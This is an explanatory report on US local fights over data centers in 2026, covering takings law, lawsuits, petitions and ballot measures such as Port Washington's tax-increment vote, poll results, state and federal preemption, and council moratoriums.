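The Constitution requires compensation when a government takes private property, and a rule that destroys a property's value can count as a taking. The US Supreme Court's main decision on building pauses is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on certain land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking.

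The Court rejected that argument 6–3. It told judges to weigh the facts of each case, including the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The majority suggested that a pause of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but it set no time limit.

Most data center moratoriums last a year or less and leave owners free to farm the land or build something else, so a takings claim against them would be hard to win. The pause in Independence County, Arkansas, also leaves other uses open, but it is more vulnerable because it lasts through 2031. A developer that has bought an expensive site solely for a data center may have a better claim than a farmer who can keep farming.

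A hold with no end date carries more risk. In August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan and Tennessee ruled that a takings claim against Nashville was ripe, or ready for a court to hear. Nashville's planning commission had put an indefinite hold on an apartment project that the city's zoning allowed by right. A council that does the same to a by-right data center could face a similar claim.

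### When opponents sue

Opponents of data centers have also gone to court, with mixed results. In Minnesota, an environmental group sued the city of Pine Island and a developer, arguing that the environmental review of a planned data center was inadequate. In May a judge temporarily blocked construction, which was due to start in July (MPR News (2026)).

The board of Sangamon County, Illinois, approved a data center in April, and on November 6 Judge Adam Giganti dismissed the county's first data center lawsuit. He cited the board's authority to regulate zoning, public health and building safety (Raju 2026, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*). The same deference could also protect a board that refuses a data center.

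Residents have had trouble getting courts to allow public votes on data centers. In March 2026 a judge ruled that the tax ordinance for the data center in Independence, Missouri, was not subject to a referendum. In June a Maryland judge similarly ruled that an ordinance on a data center zone in Frederick County was not a law subject to referendum under the county's charter (Berg (2026), in *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). Disputes over petitions or ballot measures also led to lawsuits in Marana, Arizona, and Port Washington, Wisconsin. Whether voters can overturn a council's decision may depend on how state law or a local charter classifies that decision.

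### What developers offer

Developers have also tried to prevent opposition. Early in 2026, Microsoft pledged to pay more for the electricity its data centers use. Electrical manufacturers, heating and cooling engineers, and a national laboratory were preparing guidance on energy storage and cooling. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* describes these efforts but expresses doubt that they will satisfy local officials.

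There is little evidence that the companies' promises have reduced local opposition. Heatmap had earlier recorded just over 60 towns, cities and counties with moratoriums or restrictive ordinances, a small fraction of its August count. Opposition might have grown even faster without the promises, but they clearly did not stop it.

Developers' offers seem to have worked better on officials than on residents in individual projects. The payments CRG offered Festus persuaded the council but not the voters. In San Marcos, Texas, an offer to limit water use failed to persuade even the council. Saline Township received $14 million and limits on noise, but only after its board had refused the data center and faced a lawsuit.

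In Festus and San Marcos, the developer made its offer after residents had organized. Early disclosure might work better, but few developers seem to have tried it. In Nashville, the zoo and the mayor's office said that DC BLOX had failed to engage before the backlash (Pipitone 2026, *Zoo, Mayor's Office Say DC BLOX Failed to Engage Before Backlash*). The company had met in March with the mayor's administration, which declined to offer incentives. Some officials therefore knew of its interest months before the council acted, but telling city staff about a project is much less useful to residents than telling the public.

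Some officials may not accept any offer. Jon Green, a supervisor in Johnson County, Iowa, told Heatmap that he did not know whether a responsible data center was possible, at least at a cost the developer could afford. His county adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025, although developers had shown almost no interest in the county.

### State and federal limits on local power

A state that wants more data centers can take decisions about them away from local officials. West Virginia has gone furthest, banning local control of certified projects. Its legislature justified the ban by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review.

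State laws that speed up local permits or limit the grounds for denying them leave towns some control. But they make a refusal easier to challenge, because a council needs a reason that the state accepts. In some states, an energy commission decides where large electricity users can connect to the grid. This lets the commission steer a data center toward a particular place, but permission to connect does not by itself override local zoning.

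Federal measures had not overridden local zoning by early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Effect on local refusals |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia's data center law | Enacted | Prevents localities from limiting certified projects |
| Faster permits or fewer grounds for refusal | Enacted in some states | Makes refusals harder to defend |
| Federal executive orders to speed construction | In force | Do not override local zoning |
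| National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence | Proposal to Congress | Would override state AI laws, but probably not data center laws |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Passed by the Senate | Includes protections for electricity customers |

In its framework, the Trump administration asks Congress to override state laws on AI and speed up data center construction. The December 2025 executive order underlying the framework calls for the proposed federal law to exempt state data center laws. The order also directs agencies to identify federal funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, but that part contains no exemption for data centers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, pointed out that the administration could easily have included one. States might therefore keep their legal power over data centers but risk losing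 federal funding for using it if an agency treated a data center limit as an AI law.

The Senate's permitting bill would do more about who pays for electricity than about who decides where to build. For about two days, many people in Washington feared that a late amendment would exempt data centers from the bill's protections for electricity customers. Heatmap concluded that the amendment would not create such an exemption.

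Some local officials want data centers without pressure from higher levels of government. When the Box Elder County commission in Utah advanced a 40,000-acre data center project over residents' protests, officials cited economic benefits and national security. The Regulatory Review attributes the decision to the county commission alone. The case complicates the argument for local control, because a board that can refuse a project can also approve one that many residents oppose.

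### Whether towns should have a veto

Opponents of local vetoes argue that a few local officials should not be able to block projects that benefit many people elsewhere. The Saline Township case partly supports this argument. Related Digital estimated that its data center would bring area schools $8 million a year and the township at least $1.6 million. A board elected by a community of about 2,300 people had refused revenue for schools that may also serve children from outside the township. But the developer has an interest in high estimates, and the township has since granted it a tax abatement.

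The argument about national competition is weaker when applied to a single town. Construction was still growing in 2026 despite hundreds of local limits, so one refusal is unlikely to affect the country's computing capacity. If many more places refuse and developers cannot find other sites, the harm to the country could become substantial. Refusals could also push data centers toward places with less power to object.

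Supporters of local control reply that nearby residents should have a say because they live with the noise, the traffic and the loss of farmland. The AI Now Institute, using Saline Township as an example, wants communities to prohibit any rezoning of farmland for data centers and to invest in farmland preservation (AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Rezoning Processes That Transform Agricultural Districts into Data Center Developments*). But a township that prohibited such rezoning and had no industrial land would invite the same claim that led Saline to settle. A township would be safer setting aside a suitable site for data centers and protecting the rest of its farmland.

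The power to refuse may also help local governments bargain. Saline's board changed some of the developer's terms before approving the settlement, though it negotiated under the threat of damages. A state that removes the local veto takes away much of this bargaining power unless it also sets its own limits on noise and water use. Caleb Max, who leads a trade group that represents Oracle and other AI companies, told Heatmap that the industry should admit that living next to a data center "is not an ideal situation" and make sure neighbors feel more of the benefits.

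## What voters decided in 2026 and what councils did next

On April 7, 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, a suburb of Milwaukee, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates a large tax-increment district. Cities use these districts to subsidize development, and Port Washington had recently approved one for a $15 billion data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle. Turnout was nearly 51% of registered voters, according to 98Q Country (2026).

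The vote came too late to affect that campus, which was already under construction. By early December, Americans had voted on 49 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring tighter limits had won 46 of them.

### How a tax-increment district works

A city creates a tax-increment district by drawing a boundary around parcels it wants to develop and recording their current value, known as the base value. As new construction raises the property's value, the owners pay property tax on the full amount, but the tax on the increase above the base value pays for the district's infrastructure and incentives instead of going into general budgets. For example, if a company turned $5 million of farmland into a campus worth $1 billion, the tax on $995 million would go toward the project's costs until the district had paid them off.

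After the city approved a district worth $458 million for the data center, a residents' group called Great Lakes Neighbors United gathered more than 1,000 signatures for a new ordinance. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Port Washington Passes Referendum On Data Center Deals* (2026), Christine Le Jeune, a founding member, objected to leaving such a decision to "a handful of representatives".

The group's *Petition for the Enactment of an Ordinance by Direct Legislation* (2025) relied on a Wisconsin law that requires a council to either pass a proposed ordinance unchanged or send it to the voters. The ordinance requires a public vote on any new district with a base value or project costs of $10 million or more. It doesn't mention data centers, so a large housing development that needed a district would also need voters' approval.

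Business groups objected partly for that reason. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and several construction and real estate groups sued in January to keep the question off the ballot. In the association's *Proposed ballot measure would cripple job opportunity*, its president, Dale Kooyenga, argued that state law already sets out how a city approves these districts. The city told the court that it also had legal concerns about the ordinance. Judge Adam Gerol refused to stop the election, saying "People have a right to vote," according to Halbig Ziehm's *Judge refuses to block Port TIF referendum*.

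Gerol dismissed the lawsuit on October 19. The association said it was confident that higher courts should look at the question (Schulz (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). A month earlier, a judge had rejected residents' own challenge to the data center's district (Schulz (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*). Port Washington's voters therefore control future subsidies of this kind but could not undo the data center subsidy that had angered them.

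### How a petition reaches the ballot

Port Washington's measure was an initiative, which proposes a new law. A referendum lets voters overturn a law that officials have already passed (MultiState, 2026). Councils can also put a question on the ballot themselves.

Opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, petitioned for a referendum after the county council rezoned 838 acres for data centers and created a 2,615-acre data center zone near Adamstown. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that they had until March 20 to collect 15,611 valid signatures. They submitted 24,053 the day before the deadline, and the county's election board accepted 21,029, about a third more than they needed.

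Developers and property owners sued, and the vote never took place. On June 30, Maryland's highest court upheld the earlier ruling that the county charter did not allow a referendum on this ordinance. Key (2026), in *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum*, reports a second ground, that the petition had not included the "full and accurate text of the law".

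The opponents did get a pause when, within two days of the ruling, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater stopped the county from accepting or processing new data center applications through December 31, while the state finished a study of the industry's effects. Developers must also register their expected energy use with state regulators before county review can advance (Gibson (2026), in *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development*). In September, Fitzwater rejected a proposed deal with a data center developer (Gibson (2026), in *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*), but none of these steps repealed the zone near Adamstown.

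WTOP News' *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026) cites observers who said anger over proposed data centers cost some local politicians their seats in Maryland's June primaries.

Petitions elsewhere failed for simpler reasons. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about the same number but needed roughly 5,000.

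In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's data center ordinance was too weak submitted a petition against it with 700 signatures, and the council repealed it 4–2 without an election. Mayor Russell Whipple said the council could then pass a different ordinance immediately, whereas waiting for a public vote would have suspended the old one for five months.

### Ohio's proposed amendment

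Ohio came closest to a statewide vote in 2026. A campaign called Conserve Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban building data centers with a power demand above 25 MW. The state attorney general cleared it for circulation on March 26, which left about 14 weeks to collect 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, or more than 4,200 a day.

On June 22 Conserve Ohio said it would aim for the 2027 ballot instead, according to Ballotpedia News' *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* (2026). The Massachusetts proposal, filed for 2028, would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data center before it could receive local permits.

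Conserve Ohio may have had more influence locally. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen 2026), a story from the news service Stateline, reports that it helped leaders in many Ohio communities draft ballot language. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy 2026), an analysis for a lobbying firm, reports that many of the year's local measures also used the 25 MW threshold. Ohio had 21 of the 41 local measures on the November 3 ballot.

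### The results

By November 4, voters had decided 47 local measures in 2026, by Ballotpedia's count, and had favored tighter control of data centers in 46. They did so in all six votes held earlier in the year and in 40 of the 41 on November 3. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, measures, sorts the November results by type:

| Measure | Result | Number | States |
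|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | Approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning for unincorporated areas | Approved | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval of large projects | Approved | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | Approved | 1 | Ohio |
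| Advisory vote against data centers | Approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Advisory vote for data centers | Defeated | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning for a data center | Defeated | 4 | Ohio |
| Data centers as an approved use of a site | Defeated | 1 | Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | Defeated | 1 | Ohio |
| Stricter review of large developments | Defeated | 1 | North Dakota |

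The total of 40 counts all measures equally, though their effects differ greatly. Nine were advisory, so officials may ignore them. All four rezoning measures were in Wilmington, Ohio, where opponents had petitioned to overturn the rezoning of four parcels for a single $6 billion data center. The state's supreme court had kept a separate measure to restrict data centers in Wilmington off the ballot in September (Shakur (2026), in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*). The 17 full and partial bans are the strongest evidence that voters wanted to keep data centers out rather than only supervise them.

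Bonatesta's breakdown shows which side won each vote but not by how much. Whalen describes the early results in Ohio as overwhelming in nearly every case. The earlier votes were lopsided too, with 66% for Port Washington's ordinance and 86% for Monterey Park's ban in June.

Alhambra, next to Monterey Park, approved a full ban, the only California data center measure on the November ballot. Voters in Augusta Township, Michigan, had already overturned a rezoning of farm and residential land for a proposed data center. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the approved uses of a site in the Eldorado Valley. The city owns the land, according to Krawczyk (2026) in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, so residents were also deciding how to use public property.

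Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, approved a milder measure. It requires majority approval in a public vote for any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, where the city hoped to attract a data center.

### The exception in Harwood

Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where voters rejected a limit on November 3, by 325 votes to 105. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) both described the result in their headlines as a vote in favor of data centers. The measure was about how the city reviews large developments of any kind, and would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing, and written findings supported by "substantial" evidence.

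Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said it could have affected other businesses and would have been a financial burden on such a small city. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already developing in Harwood. The city council had rezoned 320 acres for that project in September 2025. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, said the project's speed had "blindsided" residents. The result is better evidence that Harwood's voters disliked this review process than that they wanted more data centers.

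### Which places get to vote

Data center opponents won nearly every vote, partly because they had put most of the questions on the ballot. Montminy notes that of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September, 31 had qualified through citizen petitions and local governments had referred the other seven.

The 46 wins cannot show how an average American town would vote, because residents who are content with a data center have little reason to collect signatures for a petition. In Jay, Maine, nobody spoke for or against the data center there when local officials voted on it, according to MultiState, and the officials approved it unanimously. Supporters of a project rarely need a petition, because the council's approval is enough. Petitions that fall short, like Joplin's, also never appear in the results.

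Selection does not fully explain why opponents won. A small organized group can force an election, but it needs other voters to win. Port Washington's petition had just over 1,000 signatures, but the ordinance received 2,710 votes. Opponents also won in Monterey Park and Boulder City, where the local government put the question on the ballot.

### What the polls show

Opinion polls avoid this problem because they also include people in places with no petition. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School Poll, told Wisconsin Public Radio that Port Washington's result was "very much in line" with opinion across the state. In October 2025, 55% of Wisconsin voters told the poll that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. That share rose to 70% in February 2026 and was 69% in March. Franklin called the rise from October to February the biggest shift on any issue in 14 years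 of Marquette polling.

The March figure covers only Wisconsin, and pollsters did not ask people whether they would oppose a data center near their homes. Some people may think the costs of data centers generally outweigh the benefits but still want the tax revenue for their own town.

In a national poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst earlier in 2026, only 11% of Americans said they would support building an AI data center in their own community, Whalen reports. Some of the other 89% may have been neutral or unsure rather than opposed.

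In NBC's exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and the answers do not show which side those voters favored, so the poll is better evidence that people cared about the issue than that they wanted local bans.

The polls help explain why the local results were so one-sided. If about two-thirds of voters in most towns are skeptical of data centers, opponents will win nearly every election. Their record of 46 wins in 47 votes is therefore consistent with a sizable minority that supports data centers or doesn't mind them.

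Skepticism about data centers crosses party lines. In Marquette's March poll, 62% of Republicans, 69% of independents and 77% of Democrats said the costs outweighed the benefits. Port Washington is in a county that has voted Republican for more than 20 years.

### Councils after the election

Council members had reason to be cautious well before November. Voters in Festus and Independence, Missouri, had voted out officials who supported data centers. The week of the Festus election, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Krawczyk.

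Greenwood describes four cities as moving toward restrictions after the midterms. All four used pauses rather than bans, and only Boise, Idaho, adopted a new one after the election. Mayor Lauren McLean proposed it on November 6, and the city council approved it four days later, effective immediately. The pause covers what the city calls "mega data centers", and Boise had no applications for one.

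McLean was unusually direct in arguing that cities act because states have not. "In the absence of a statewide moratorium, I'm pulling the emergency brake," the mayor said. McLean also said that such data centers "don't belong anywhere in Idaho", so new state rules on electricity rates or water would probably not have satisfied the mayor unless the state also stopped construction.

MultiState sees local ballot measures across the country as an alternative that communities turned to after Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's statewide moratorium. The votes in four Maine towns that approved limits in November fit this account. It cannot be true of the earliest measures, since Port Washington voted, and opponents in Frederick County filed their signatures, before the veto. South Dakota's legislature deliberately left the matter to local governments by passing a law that prevents the state from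 limiting their power to regulate or ban data centers.

The other three cities in Greenwood's account had begun acting before the election. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended an existing pause. The Memphis city council rejected an 18-month moratorium on a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5 on October 20. Council members discussed permanent rules on November 9 but did not vote on any.

Memphis' draft ordinance lists specific effects of large data centers, including their need for backup generators, substations and water. The Imperial County ruling suggests that the list may help the city if a developer sues, although Tennessee courts would apply different law.

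In August, Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium while officials wrote zoning rules for data centers. On November 9, with only about a month left, the city council debated the proposed rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission. One council member, Marco Yepez-Gomez, had originally wanted a longer moratorium.

### The December votes

Developers won their clearest victory of the year in Clarksville, Arkansas. On December 1, voters there approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm had begun building earlier in 2026 (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

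The city council had authorized the bonds in July, and residents collected 425 signatures to put each of its two ordinances to a vote. One allows up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements, and the other allows up to $5 billion for land, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Under the ordinances, the companies would also lease the project and make payments in place of taxes. The limit is far above the project's reported cost of $6.6 billion, perhaps to leave room for computers that a tenant would buy and later replace.

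McCauley points out that Clarksville voted on the financing, not directly on whether the data center would be built. In Harwood, too, a data center was already going ahead. Voters may be less willing to impose limits when a project seems certain, or when refusing would mainly cost the town money. Port Washington's voters were in a similar position but still chose to restrict future subsidies.

Two more votes were due later in December. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium on new or expanded data centers. The day after the November election, the town's select board had lowered the proposed size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, so the pause would cover even quite small facilities.

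On December 15, voters in Mandan, North Dakota, were to vote on a ban on data centers that use 25 MW or more. Stark Power wanted to build one there but had not started construction and still needed the city's approval, so a ban could stop the project before the city decided on it.
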